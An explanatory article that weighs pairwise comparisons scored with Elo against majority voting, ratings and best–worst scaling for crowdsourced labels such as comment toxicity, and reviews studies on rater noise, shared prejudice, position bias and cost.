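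In one test, the researchers raised the number of votes per item from 3 to 13 and increased the number of comparison tasks to match. Comparisons did better throughout, though their lead shrank slightly as the votes increased. The thresholds in this test had a variance of 1. If perception ambiguity stayed at 0.5, ratings would need five times as many answers as differences by the formula for exact numbers, so the setting strongly favoured comparisons. The researchers did not report a matching test in which perceptions were the main source of disagreement. By the formula, the two methods would come close to a draw there, however many judgements the newspaper buys.

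The simulation also varied each source of error separately, which Narimanzadeh and colleagues list as a limitation, but the sources interact. Because σ² and τ² are added together in the formula for votes, the same threshold diversity reduces accuracy more when raters' perceptions are similar than when they are scattered.

### Does majority voting waste votes?

Narimanzadeh and colleagues give a second reason to expect comparisons to do better, which is that every comparison goes into the scores, while majority voting discards the minority's answers. When three raters split two to one, a third of the answers are lost, and with larger panels the loss can be nearly half. The lost answers always come from people with the less popular opinion, so the result moves away from the population's average. The researchers liken this to running a survey and reporting only the most common answer.

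The newspaper could avoid the loss without comparisons by recording the share of "toxic" votes, which would be 2/3 for comment D and 1/3 for C. If it then needs labels, the natural rule is to call a comment toxic when more than half the votes are "toxic", which gives the same labels as the majority vote. In the simulation, where thresholds centre on the cut-off, this is also the best rule for three anonymous votes. Discarding minority votes therefore explains none of the difference in f1 scores, which at equal numbers of tasks comes entirely from asking raters to compare and from scoring the results.

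The argument has more force when the newspaper wants to know how toxic a comment is. Suppose σ is 0.5 and τ is 1, and two comments sit 0.5 and 1.5 above the cut-off. About 67 per cent of raters would call the first toxic and 91 per cent the second. A majority vote gives both comments the same label, but the share of raters who call each one toxic ranks them correctly. Estimating these shares well takes many votes. For the first comment, the estimate is typically off by 27 percentage points with three votes and by 9 points with 30.

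Differences between raters' thresholds make a three-vote label unreliable, but they also let the share of votes measure how toxic a comment is. If everyone had the same threshold and perceived the same toxicity, two comments above that threshold would both get 100 per cent of the votes, and the shares could not separate them. When thresholds vary, a more toxic comment crosses more of them and so gets a larger share.

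Majority voting also ignores who cast each vote, which can matter for labels. Ana called four of the five comments toxic and Chloe only one, so "toxic" from Chloe is much stronger evidence than "toxic" from Ana. A statistical model could estimate each rater's threshold from how often they say "toxic" and adjust their votes to account for it. In the simulation each rater cast about 15 votes, which is enough for a rough estimate if thresholds vary widely. Narimanzadeh and colleagues compared Elo only with plain majorities, so their results do not show how much of Elo's lead would remain if the same votes were analysed better.

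### When comparing beats scoring

Raters can also give each comment a score, say from 0 to 100. Scores seem bound to provide more information than comparisons, because each score can take 101 values and two scores can be compared to see which comment rates higher.

Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested this reasoning in seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk. In each, they randomly assigned 100 workers either to give numbers or to compare pairs. They then turned the numbers into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive answers was larger. They counted wrong answers in the five tasks where they knew the truth, and disagreements between workers' answers in the other two, on taglines and search results, which had no right answer.

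The final journal version, *Topology-dependent Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, reports these errors and median times for a whole task:

| Task | Error, comparing | Error, numbers turned into comparisons | Time, comparing | Time, giving numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
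| Misspelled words in a text | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Quality of product taglines | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Relevance of search results | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |

Comparing produced fewer errors in six of the seven tasks. Differences in how workers use a scale cannot easily explain this, because each converted comparison used two numbers from the same worker, and somebody who overestimates every age by ten years still gets the order right. The researchers conclude that people do not compare two things by scoring each and subtracting. Narimanzadeh and colleagues cite a related idea from psychology, that seeing two things side by side gives all raters a shared reference point. People can easily see that a half-smile is more of a smile than a blank face, even if they find it hard to say whether it counts as smiling.

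The simulation's raters form two separate perceptions and subtract one from the other, which multiplies the noise by √2. Shah and colleagues say people do not compare things this way. If a direct comparison has less noise than that, as *Topology-dependent Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* infers from these results, the simulation underrates comparisons.

The evidence is weakest for the kind of judgement that the newspaper needs. The two largest gaps were for circles and piano notes, which involve simple perception and have factual answers. The gap was 4 points for the relevance of search results, and comparing did slightly worse for taglines. Workers who compared taglines disagreed 44 per cent of the time, against the 50 per cent expected from coin flips. The 2014 version had reported that comparisons did better for taglines too. It had also put the error for distances at 46 per cent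 when workers gave numbers, while the final version put it at 20 per cent.

Fewer errors per answer do not guarantee better final scores, because each comparison still says less than a number. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, worked out how the two effects balance. They measured each method by its minimax risk, the error that the best possible calculation makes in the worst case. If σ_c is the noise in a number, the average squared error per item is

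σ_c²N/n

For comparisons, the error is also proportional to σ²N/n, where σ is the noise in the whole comparison, not in one perception. It is multiplied by a factor that depends on σ and on how widely the items spread. Since both methods' errors are proportional to N/n, the better method is the same for 20 items as for 200, as long as raters judge every pair equally often and there are enough answers.

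The theory does not establish how low the noise must be. In the 2014 version, the factor for comparisons lies somewhere between 0.0008κ and 5/κ², where κ is at most 1/4. Even when κ is 1/4, the upper limit is 400,000 times the lower one. Shah and colleagues therefore recommend piloting both methods on a few items with known answers to measure the noise, then using comparisons if their noise is low enough. Toxicity has no known answers, so the newspaper would have to measure disagreement between raters instead, as Shah and colleagues did for taglines.

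They also checked the final scores for three tasks, repeatedly picking five workers from each group. The table shows the squared error (lower is better) and Kendall's tau, which measures agreement with the true order. Tau is 1 for a perfect ranking and around 0 for a random one.

| Task | Squared error, comparing | Squared error, giving numbers | Tau, comparing | Tau, giving numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
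| Misspelled words | 0.358 | 0.350 | 0.277 | 0.129 |
| Distances | 0.168 | 0.330 | 0.547 | 0.085 |
| Piano notes | 0.444 | 0.508 | 0.513 | 0.304 |

Comparing gave the better order every time, but its squared error was clearly lower only for distances. The distance result needs some caution. A tau of 0.085 means that about 54 per cent of pairs were in the right order, which fits the old error rate of 46 per cent much better than the revised 20 per cent. Shah and colleagues revised the error rate in the 2015 version, but the aggregate figures there are the same as in 2014, so they may not have been recalculated. Another possible explanation is that a few wild guesses in miles distorted the averages.

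Scores can be useful even when raters' scales have nothing in common. *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (2018) proves that, however arbitrarily raters distort their scores, some method that uses the scores beats every method that uses only the rankings they imply. This is consistent with the Mechanical Turk results, because the proof concerns rankings derived from scores, which inherit the scores' errors, whereas workers who compared items directly made different and usually fewer errors.

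Comparisons are more likely to improve on votes than on scores. A yes-or-no vote is as coarse as a comparison, so it lacks the detail that can make a noisy score worthwhile, and it still depends on the rater's threshold.

### What a comparison costs

A rater reads two texts to make a comparison but only one to label a comment, so treating one comparison as equal to one vote ignores the extra reading. Narimanzadeh and colleagues regard equal numbers of tasks as a roughly equal use of resources, and cite research in which people judged search results faster by comparing them. In their own Twitter experiment, a comparison took between 45 seconds and a minute, but they did not time votes.

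If each item appeared in only one pair, one comparison on Mechanical Turk took between 0.9 and 1.5 times as long as one number, with taglines at the top of that range. Comparing looks nearly twice as fast in the Mechanical Turk times because they cover whole tasks, and workers who compared would have given half as many answers to the same questions. In *To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021), a study of computer-generated gestures, people finished a page about six seconds faster when they compared than when they rated, but they did not clearly prefer either method.

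Both studies compared the time raters took to make comparisons with the time they took to give scores on a scale. A simple "toxic" or "not toxic" vote may be quicker than either, so it remains uncertain how many votes a rater could cast in the time one comparison takes. The number should be close to one for photographs that a rater takes in at a glance, and closer to two for long texts, where reading takes most of the time.

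Suppose a comparison costs as much as c votes. By the formula for exact numbers, comparisons give the smaller random error for the same money if

1 + τ²/σ² > c

If a comparison costs the same as a vote, comparisons reduce random error whenever people's thresholds vary at all. If it costs 1.5 times as much, τ must be at least 0.71 times σ, and if it costs twice as much, thresholds must vary more than perceptions do. The required variation is somewhat higher for lopsided pairs and lower if people compare more accurately than the model assumes.

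Narimanzadeh and colleagues offer no direct way to measure τ or σ, but the newspaper could estimate their ratio by having 20 raters label the same 100 comments. If some raters call 70 comments toxic and others 20, but they largely agree on which are the worst, differing thresholds are the main problem and comparisons are worth paying for. If each rater labels about 40 comments toxic but they choose different ones, the newspaper should spend the money on more raters, whichever method it uses.

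## Do comparisons reduce bias?

The title of the 2023 study by Narimanzadeh and colleagues states that pairwise comparisons reduce bias as well as error. They claim that majority voting amplifies a prejudice that raters share, and that comparisons are less likely to do so. They do not claim that comparisons remove the prejudice, and they write that other parts of a labelling project should deal with it.

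The rater model explains why comparisons leave a shared prejudice in place. Suppose that a mention of being gay adds b to every rater's perception of a comment's toxicity. If the first of two comments contains such a mention and the second doesn't, then

P(first wins) = Φ((μ₁ + b − μ₂) / (σ√2))

Unlike a tendency to find everything toxic, the prejudice doesn't cancel, because it affects only one of the two comments. With the earlier figures for comment C, a prejudice of 1.5 points and a perception ambiguity of 2, the comment that mentions being gay would win 70 per cent of its comparisons with an equally toxic comment that doesn't. If both comments mention being gay, the prejudice does cancel, so Elo can rank comments correctly within each group while placing one whole group too high.

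### How majority voting enlarges a prejudice

Suppose half of all raters would call a comment toxic, but its formal English makes them more lenient and lowers the chance of a "toxic" vote to 40 per cent. Majority voting amplifies this 10-point bias. With three raters, the majority labels the comment toxic 35 per cent of the time; with eleven, 25 per cent; and with 101, about 2 per cent. Without the bias, each of these figures would be 50 per cent.

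Majority voting can also shrink the effect of a prejudice, as Narimanzadeh and colleagues acknowledge. If leniency lowers the chance of a "toxic" vote from 95 to 85 per cent, the chance of a "toxic" majority falls only from 99 to 94 per cent with three votes, and hardly changes with eleven. With three votes, the effect of a small prejudice grows for borderline comments, where the chance of a "toxic" vote is between about 21 and 79 per cent, and shrinks for the rest.

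The newspaper could avoid enlarging the bias by keeping the share of "toxic" votes instead of the majority label. The expected share for the borderline comment would be 10 points too low whether the newspaper collected three votes or 300.

The effect of a prejudice also depends on the voting rule. If a comment needed three "toxic" votes out of three, the prejudice would lower its chance of being labelled toxic from 12.5 to 6.4 per cent, or by almost half. *Beyond representation* (Jain and Miller, 2025) found the opposite in a laboratory experiment on hiring, where the gender gap disappeared when a group had to decide unanimously. However, people who have to agree may influence one another, while raters who vote separately cannot.

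### What a cut-off does to Elo scores

An Elo score, like a share of votes, reflects raters' prejudice without amplifying it. The newspaper can amplify that prejudice when it labels every comment above a cut-off.

With the simulation's default settings of 0.5 for both perception ambiguity and threshold diversity, the borderline comment's drop from 50 to 40 per cent corresponds to a fall of 0.18 in perceived toxicity. This example assumes that the prejudice affects only this comment, so the rest of the scale stays the same. By the earlier formula for exact numbers, three comparisons per comment leave a typical error of 0.29 in its score, so it would score above the cut-off 27 per cent of the time. With 36 comparisons per comment, the most the simulation used, that would fall to 2 per cent.

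Real comparisons carry less information than exact numbers, so the true figures would be closer to 50 per cent. As the newspaper bought more comparisons, though, they would move in the same direction, because a more precise score has less noise to hide a small shift across the cut-off. Majority voting enlarges the prejudice for the same reason. With either method, the prejudice grows because a borderline comment is forced into a yes-or-no label.

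### The bias simulation

Narimanzadeh and colleagues simulated bias by giving half the items an irrelevant feature. They drew each rater's weight for that feature from the distribution 2Beta(2,16) − 1. The weights can range from −1 to 1, but they average −0.78 and are almost never positive, so practically every rater marked these items down. This prejudice is strong enough to push an average item down to about the 22nd percentile.

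The study measured bias only on items with the feature, and concluded that comparisons were less prone to increase it than majority voting. However, a difference between the two methods' zero points could produce the same result.

The simulation's Elo scores always average zero. If half the items have a certain feature and raters mark those items down by 0.78, the average perceived value falls by 0.39, and the zero of the Elo scale falls with it. Items with the feature then score 0.39 too low, and the other items score 0.39 too high. Majority voting does not cause this shift, because the raters' thresholds stay the same.

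The next figures follow from the study's settings if all noise is ignored, but they are not from the study itself. As before, the Elo cut-off is a score of zero.

| | Positive labels, items with the feature | Positive labels, other items | Gap | Wrong labels, all items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prejudice | 50% | 50% | 0 points | 0% |
| Majority voting | 22% | 50% | 28 points | 14% |
| Elo | 35% | 65% | 30 points | 15% |

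Elo produces a slightly wider gap than voting between items with the feature and items without it, and slightly more wrong labels overall. Items with the feature lose 15 points under Elo instead of 28, but the other items gain 15 points that they do not deserve. If we looked only at the items with the feature, Elo would appear to cut the bias nearly in half.

The apparent benefit also depends on how common the feature is. If only a tenth of the items had it, the average would barely move, and Elo would label 24 per cent of those items positive, compared with 22 per cent under voting. A newspaper with few comments that mention being gay would therefore gain almost nothing. It could also produce the same shift without comparisons, by ranking comments by their share of "toxic" votes and labelling the top half.

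Noise changes these figures only slightly. With the default settings, the gap between the two groups would be 24 points with single votes, 26 with three-vote majorities and 28 with very many votes. Majority voting therefore amplifies the prejudice, but only by a few points across the whole pool, because most items are not borderline.

The simulation therefore gives little reason to believe that comparisons reduce bias. Narimanzadeh and colleagues have published their Elo software, so anyone could rebuild the test and check this by counting labels in both groups. Rerunning it with the feature on a tenth of the items would show how much the advantage depends on the moving zero.

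### Seeing two items together

The simulation assumes that a rater is equally prejudiced whether judging one item or comparing two. Bohnet, van Geen and Bazerman (2012), in *When Performance Trumps Gender Bias*, found that this assumption can be wrong. They had 554 American students play employers, who earned a dollar for each correct answer their chosen worker had given in the second round of a task. The task was either adding numbers, which people associate with men, or finding words in a grid, which they associate with women. Men and women did about equally well.

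The employers knew each worker's gender and first-round score, which was either 10 (the average) or 9. Some employers saw one worker and could accept that person or take a random one. Others saw a man and a woman with different scores and could choose either of them or a random worker.

In the adding task, 65 per cent of employers accepted the man with a score of 9 when they saw him alone, but only 44 per cent accepted the woman with a score of 10. When the two appeared together, 57 per cent chose the woman and 3 per cent the man. Across both tasks, employers accepted a worker who fitted the stereotype 66 per cent of the time when shown that worker alone. When workers appeared side by side, employers chose those who fitted it 32 per cent of the time and those who didn't 31 per cent of the time. Some of the fall from 66 to 32 per cent comes from having a third option, but that cannot explain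 why the preference for one gender vanished.

This supports the claim that comparing can reduce prejudice better than the simulation does, because real people made the choices. The result may not carry over to toxicity. The employers saw scores that were relevant to the job and easy to compare, and in every pair one worker's score was higher. Raters who compare two comments have no such score. When Bohnet and colleagues tested greater attention to scores and the weaker effect of stereotypes together, only the first remained statistically significant. The employers may have looked at whatever was easiest to compare, which in this case was also the right basis for choosing.

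Comparisons can reduce bias when the feature that is easiest to compare is the one that matters, but it often isn't. In an experiment that Bohnet and colleagues describe, people who saw a single serving of ice cream offered more money for a small portion overflowing a tiny cup than for a large portion in a huge, half-empty one. People who saw both offered more for the large portion, because amount is hard to judge alone but easy to judge side by side. With comments, the easiest thing to compare may be the number of swear words. Raters could then give swearing more weight and judge a polite threat less toxic than a harmless rant, although they would have called the threat toxic if they had seen it alone. Length could have the same effect when raters compare chatbot replies, since it is just as easy to compare.

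This effect changes what raters perceive before they answer, so no scoring rule can correct it. The newspaper could test for it in a pilot by asking some raters to compare polite threats with harmless swearing and others to rate the same comments one at a time. If the two groups rank the comments in opposite orders, the newspaper should rewrite the instructions to tell raters what to look for.

A neighbouring item can also change how strong a quality looks, which psychologists call a contrast effect. The man with a score of 9 looked acceptable alone but poor beside somebody with a 10. This does little harm when raters only have to choose between two items. If a threat makes the insult next to it look milder, raters still pick the threat as worse, and Elo records the same result. The main drawback is that raters may say "equal" less often.

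Contrast matters more if the newspaper also wants absolute ratings, for instance to find an anchor. An insult shown beside a threat may get a lower rating than it would alone, so raters should give absolute ratings to comments shown alone. If raters judge how much worse one comment is than the other, random pairing helps because each comment is then compared with both mild and vile ones.

### Left or right

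Comparisons remove the effect of differences between raters' thresholds, but raters may favour the item in one position. *The paired A–Not A design within signal detection theory* explains that forced choices between two items can show this position bias, while yes-or-no judgements can show a bias towards one answer, especially in hard tasks.

Even a small position bias matters if one item always appears on the same side. Suppose two comments are equally toxic, and raters click the left one without thinking 10 per cent of the time. The left comment will win 55 per cent of the comparisons, which gives it a lead of 35 Elo points. Adding more raters will not remove this lead.

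The share of raters who favour one side varies greatly between projects. Xu, Xiong and colleagues (2016), in *False Discovery Rate Control and Statistical Quality Assessment of Annotators*, searched four sets of human comparisons for such raters, using a method designed to keep wrong flags to about one in ten. They flagged 17 of 94 people who had judged which of two faces was older, 36 of 340 who had chosen between universities, and 6 of 346 who had judged which text was harder to read. Some had clicked the same side every time, including one person who chose the left face in all 63 comparisons, while others had favoured one side without always choosing it.

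The remaining set was about image quality, and the 20 raters flagged for one of its pictures all favoured the left. Xu and colleagues traced this to the website, which selected the left button by default, so a lazy rater could submit answers without choosing. Correcting for position bias in the age data changed the order of some faces with similar scores, and the new order agreed better with their known ages.

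Counting how often a rater picks one side is not enough to identify bias. Two people in the reading study each chose the left text six times out of six. The method flagged the one who agreed with the overall ranking three times, but not the one who agreed five times. For the second rater, the harder text may often have been on the left by chance.

Position bias seems weaker when people compare chatbot replies. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of AI models in several languages, repeated a random tenth of its comparisons with the replies' positions swapped. Human verdicts stayed the same more than 90 per cent of the time on average. Ordinary inconsistency would also change some verdicts, so position probably explains only part of the changes.

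In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) found that raters preferred the second reply in 41.6 per cent of tasks and the first in 36.5 per cent. Raters may have favoured whichever reply they read last. But the second reply also got the higher helpfulness rating in 39.3 per cent of tasks, against 33.9 per cent for the first, so better models may have written more of the second replies. The ratings don't show which explanation is right, because raters could see both replies when they rated them, and the order could have influenced the ratings as well as the preferences.

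A change at Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites, makes it easier to separate the effect of order from that of quality. In August 2009, the network began listing answers with equal scores in random order instead of from oldest to newest. *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems* (2019) compares users' choices before and after the change. An older answer was up to 30 per cent more likely to be chosen when it came first than when the order was random. The preference for the first answer grew as the list got longer, so the effect is probably smaller when people see only two answers.

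The simplest remedy is to put each item on a random side, so that raters' habit of favouring the left helps every item about equally. A rater who clicks left without thinking on some share of comparisons then adds the same error as one who answers that share at random, and more comparisons can average it out. Showing each pair equally often in both orders removes any chance imbalance in which item appears on the left. The website should also have no preselected button.

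Letting raters answer "equal" should help too, because those who see no difference don't have to choose arbitrarily. Wang and colleagues left that option out to try to make raters look harder at small differences. In 45.5 per cent of pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, raters still consistently preferred one reply, so there were differences to find. Randomising the sides is even more important in a project that forces a choice for this reason.

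When a project has already collected its comparisons, it can estimate each rater's position bias and adjust for it. Bugakova, Fedorova and colleagues (2019), in *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases*, do this by extending the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A beats B) = w f(s_A − s_B) + (1 − w) f(r·x)

Here f is the logistic curve, s_A and s_B are the items' scores, and w is the chance that the rater judges the items themselves. Otherwise the rater reacts to irrelevant features, listed in x, such as which item is on the left. The weights r describe how strongly that rater reacts to each feature.

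Bugakova and colleagues tested their model on 13,856 human comparisons of how hard texts were to read, and it ranked the texts more accurately than the older models they tried. It stayed accurate when they added simulated raters who always chose the first text, while the others got worse. In another test, people on a crowdsourcing site owned by Yandex compared the first page of Google's results with the fifth page of Yandex's. The new model correctly favoured Google, but so did the plain Bradley–Terry model. When the researchers used a different set of searches and added raters who always chose the left-hand option and others who always chose Yandex, a model that tracks only each rater's reliability looked more stable than theirs.

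### Correcting a shared prejudice

Position bias is easy to correct because a project can change where each item appears without changing the items. Prejudice about the content of the items is harder to correct. If every rater overestimates the toxicity of comments that mention being gay by 1.5 points, the comparisons look exactly as they would if those comments really were 1.5 points more toxic.

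*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) presents an algorithm that estimates how biased each rater is against a group of items, then adjusts for that bias when ranking the items. In experiments, it produced rankings closer to the true ranking than methods that ignored the bias. But the algorithm assumes that a rater is equally biased against every item in a group, and the paper acknowledges that a gap between groups may reflect a real difference.

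*Fair Pairs* (2024) deals with the same problem by adopting a "we are all equal" view, which assumes that bias rather than ability explains why one group does worse. That assumption may be sensible for job applicants, but it is risky for comments. People who mention being gay may mostly be describing their own lives, so their comments really would be less toxic than average. Forcing the two groups to have the same average would then make their comments look more toxic than they are. *Fair Pairs* also warns that bias can enter before any rater answers, if a project compares some groups or popular items more often than others. Random pairing guards against that as well.

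Hiding the irrelevant feature avoids these assumptions. Narimanzadeh and colleagues removed real names and profile pictures from the tweets in their own experiment with human raters. CEPR's *What hiding applicant names reveals about discrimination in evaluations* (2025) describes a test of this approach at a large academic conference. Hiding authors' names eliminated the gap in acceptance rates between students and senior researchers and reduced the score differences linked to the rank of their institutions. Scores given without names predicted later citations and publications as well as scores given with names.

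The newspaper can hide a commenter's name, but not a mention of being gay in the comment itself. It could measure the prejudice by removing the mention from copies of some comments and having different raters judge each version. If the originals consistently receive higher scores, and removing the mention has not otherwise changed the meaning, the difference estimates the prejudice. The newspaper could then subtract it from the scores of similar comments before applying a cut-off. This works with Elo scores and shares of votes, but not with majority labels, because they don't show by how much a comment passed or failed.

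## What have experiments with human raters found?

The case for comparisons has so far rested mostly on formulas and a simulation. Narimanzadeh and colleagues did collect human judgements, but only comparisons. They asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk which of two Twitter conversations about climate change showed more disagreement. Two workers judged each of the 820 possible pairs of 41 conversations. No workers voted on whether a single conversation was controversial, so the Elo scores could not be compared with majority labels. The study also lacked an independent measure of how controversial each conversation was, which the researchers considered beyond its scale. They printed three conversations to show that the scores look reasonable: an argument about face masks ranked 1st, an exchange about Starbucks and dairy milk 20th, and a chat about snow in New York 40th. That order is sensible,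 but majority voting might have produced it too.

Evidence from people therefore has to come from other studies, most of which test pairwise comparison against an average of ratings, not a majority of yes-or-no votes. Ratings are harder to beat than votes because they carry more detail, so where pairwise comparison narrowly beats ratings, it might beat votes by more, though only a test with votes can show that.

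### Comparisons against yes-or-no labels

The closest test of the newspaper's choice comes from research on word complexity. Software that simplifies texts has to identify the words readers find hard, and people disagree about which those are. For *Comparative judgments are more consistent than binary classification for labelling word complexity* (2019), Gooding, Kochmar and colleagues recruited 30 native English speakers aged 21 to 30, all with graduate degrees. Each person did two tasks, with ten sentences from news articles in each. In one task, they clicked on every word they considered complex, with a minimum of three per sentence. In the other, they ranked words from the sentence from least to most complex. Half of the participants started with each task.

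| | Ordering words | Clicking on complex words |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | 0.68 | 0.39 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Time per sentence | 29 s | 39 s |

Krippendorff's alpha uses the same scale as kappa but works for any number of raters. On both measures, people agreed much more when they ordered words.

The design helped the ordering task, however. Gooding and colleagues chose the words using older data in which 20 people had marked the complex words. They picked sentences with hard words, which at least ten of the 20 had marked, medium words (six to nine) and easy words (one to five). In their example, 14 people had marked "politicizing", nine "warily" and two "trip". Most readers would put those three in the same order, though two medium words would have been harder to order. But the older raters had split nine to eleven on whether "warily" is complex, so new raters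 were likely to split on it as well. The design therefore combined easy comparisons with words on which threshold diversity does the most damage to labels.

The clicking task also required people to search the whole sentence for hard words, and between them they marked 62 different words in ten sentences. Someone who overlooked a hard word gave the same answer as someone who found it easy, and a reader who saw only one hard word still had to click on two more. Gooding and colleagues acknowledge that preselecting the words explains part of the time saved.

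They also measured how well individuals agreed, and did not combine the answers into majority labels. A majority can be reliable even when individuals agree poorly. Suppose half the words are complex, and each rater labels a word correctly 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others. Kappa between two raters is then only 0.36, but a majority of 15 is right more than 99 per cent of the time. The study supports the claim that people differ less when they order items than when they label them, but how much better the final labels would be is still unknown.

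### Fifteen experts and 150 paintings

*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, from May 2026, is the most thorough test of pairwise comparison against ratings. Its raters were 15 specialists in traditional Chinese painting, five each for flower-and-bird, landscape and figure painting. Each first rated 50 paintings in their speciality from 1 to 5 on brush technique, colour, composition, artistic conception and overall quality, which gave 3,750 ratings in total. After a two-day break, they each compared 612 of the 1,225 possible pairs on the same qualities, with ties allowed, which gave 45,900 comparisons.

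The researchers made the test of ratings fair by having the experts first study reference paintings that illustrated each score. The experts could look at these paintings again at any time.

To measure agreement between the experts, the researchers ranked the 50 paintings separately for each expert, using Elo for the comparisons. They calculated Kendall's W, which measures how similar several rankings are, from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. W averaged 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. These values correspond to an average correlation between two experts' rankings of 0.74 for comparisons and 0.62 for ratings. Agreement was higher with comparisons in 14 of the 15 combinations of category and quality. On a related measure, the gap was widest for overall quality and artistic conception and narrowest for colour, as we would expect if comparing helps most when the criterion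 is vague.

These figures overstate how well comparisons work, because the experts made about twelve times as many comparisons as ratings. Each expert rated a painting once for each quality but compared it about 24 times. With that many comparisons, one careless choice had little effect on a painting's rank, but a careless rating could move it many places.

The researchers therefore also measured agreement one judgement at a time. For each of the 612 pairs, they worked out which painting each expert had rated higher, or whether the two ratings tied. This gave each expert one verdict per pair under each method, so neither method could benefit from averaging over more judgements.

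| Agreement among five experts | Comparisons | Ratings turned into comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Fleiss' kappa (Cohen's kappa for larger groups) | 0.373 | 0.306 |
| Pairs on which all five agreed | 42.4% | 28.7% |
| Pairs on which at least four agreed | 65.6% | 52.7% |

Comparisons still led in 12 of the 15 combinations, so their advantage does not come from numbers alone. Some of it may come from the short rating scale. One expert gave a 1 or a 5 in 81 per cent of ratings. A rater who does that gives equal scores to about a third of all pairs, even when they think one painting is clearly better. A scale from 0 to 100 would have avoided many of those ties.

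The control did not equalise the work, either. Rating took the experts about 7 hours in total, and comparing took 108. The Spearman–Brown formula, a standard one, estimates how dependable an average becomes as more people contribute. Applied to the correlations of 0.74 and 0.62, it implies that ratings from nine experts per category would have been as dependable as comparisons from five. Those ratings would have taken about 13 hours, at 28 minutes per expert.

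The project probably collected more comparisons than it needed, so this isn't a fair measure of what the method requires, but it still matters when choosing a method. Comparisons get more information from each expert, which helps when experts are scarce but have time to spare, while a project that can easily find more raters may do better to collect more ratings.

### How the paintings got their scores

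The comparisons ranked the paintings within each category but, as with the newspaper's comments, could not show how good any of them were. They also could not show whether the best landscape was better than the best figure painting, because nobody had compared the two. The researchers used the ratings to answer both questions.

For each combination of category and quality, the researchers looked for two paintings at each of levels 2, 3 and 4 to use as anchors, choosing those on which the experts' ratings agreed most closely. They left out levels 1 and 5 to avoid distortions at the ends of the scale. Some combinations had only three anchors because so few paintings were suitable.

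They then ran Elo through all the comparisons 150 times. Every painting started at 1500, and K started at 32 and shrank slightly with each pass. After every pass, they moved each anchor 15 per cent of the way back towards a target score, with 400 points between the targets for neighbouring levels. In comparisons that involved an anchor, K was only 6, so that a few results could not drag the anchor far from its target. The other paintings moved freely and settled above, below or between the anchors. Finally, the researchers converted each Elo score R into a rating with an S-shaped curve:

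rating = 1 + 4 / (1 + e^−(aR + b))

They chose a and b so that the curve fitted the anchors' average ratings in all 15 combinations at once, which put landscapes and figure paintings on the same scale.

As a check, they repeated the calculation with Davidson's version of the Bradley–Terry model, with and without anchors:

| Elo against Davidson | With anchors | Without anchors |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the two rankings | 0.995 | 0.999 |
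| Average difference in score, on the 1–5 scale | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Combinations with similar score distributions | 15 of 15 | 8 of 15 |

With comparisons alone and no ratings as anchors, the two methods still ranked the paintings in almost exactly the same order, but their quality scores differed more.

The close match with anchors does not prove the scores are right, because both calculations used the same comparisons and anchors. If the five experts were all too generous to one anchor, both sets of scores would be too high near it. The researchers also tried several settings and used the match between the two methods to judge them, so the 15 out of 15 result partly reflects tuning.

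### Best–worst scaling and a simple slider

Best–worst scaling reduces the work needed per comparison by getting several comparisons from a single question. A rater sees four items and picks the one with the most of a quality and the one with the least. If Ana sees comments A, B, D and E and picks E as the most toxic and A as the least, her two choices give the order of every pair except B and D, which is five of the six possible pairs.

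Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, compared best–worst scaling with average ratings on a nine-point scale. Crowdworkers judged how positive or negative 3,207 English words and short phrases were, giving about 64,000 answers for each method. A term's best–worst score was the percentage of times people picked it as the most positive minus the percentage of times they picked it as the least positive.

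The researchers repeatedly split the answers from each method into random halves, scored the terms from each half, and correlated the two sets of scores. The correlation averaged 0.98 for best–worst scaling and 0.95 for ratings. Best–worst scaling needed only 30 per cent as many answers as ratings did to reach 0.95. The methods differed little on single words, with correlations of 0.98 and 0.96, but much more on positive phrases that contained a negation, such as "nothing wrong", with 0.79 for best–worst scaling and 0.17 for ratings. When the same workers rated a term a second time, they changed their answer in 37 per cent of cases, by 1.27 points on average.

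Comparing the methods by number of answers favours best–worst scaling, because each best–worst answer requires the rater to read four items and make two choices. Kiritchenko and Mohammad did not measure this extra effort. *Baby Bear* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which best–worst answers took about 4.5 times as long as simple category labels. If the same ratio held here, collecting 30 per cent as many answers with best–worst scaling would still take about 35 per cent longer in total.

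Han and colleagues first thought best–worst scaling was more robust than direct rating, but ended up recommending direct rating. They began by building a version of best–worst scaling for large collections, which sorts items in rounds. Workers see the current highest and lowest items together with two new ones, and their choices place every item in a top, middle or bottom group. The next round splits each group again, so three rounds produce 27 ordered groups. The method works, but people must be paid to read the whole collection again in every round.

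The researchers looked for a cheaper method that would come close to the best–worst ranking. Workers rated how positive 100 Amazon product reviews were, with ten workers for each review on each type of scale. The scales included seven labelled options, a slider, and a blank line on which workers clicked. The plain slider was the quickest, and its results were similar to the best–worst ranking. They conclude that others can "comfortably rely" on direct rating.

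The researchers could also check their results against the stars that the reviewers themselves had given the products, which few such studies can do. The average slider rating and the average rating on the seven-option scale each correlated with the stars at 0.88. For the best–worst ranking, the researchers report that average stars rose from the lower groups to the higher ones, but they give no matching correlation, so it is unclear which method came closer to what the reviewers felt.

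The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Kiritchenko and Mohammad also found that, with ten ratings per item, ratings of single words were nearly as consistent as best–worst scores. Comparing had an advantage mainly when there were fewer answers or the phrases were more difficult.

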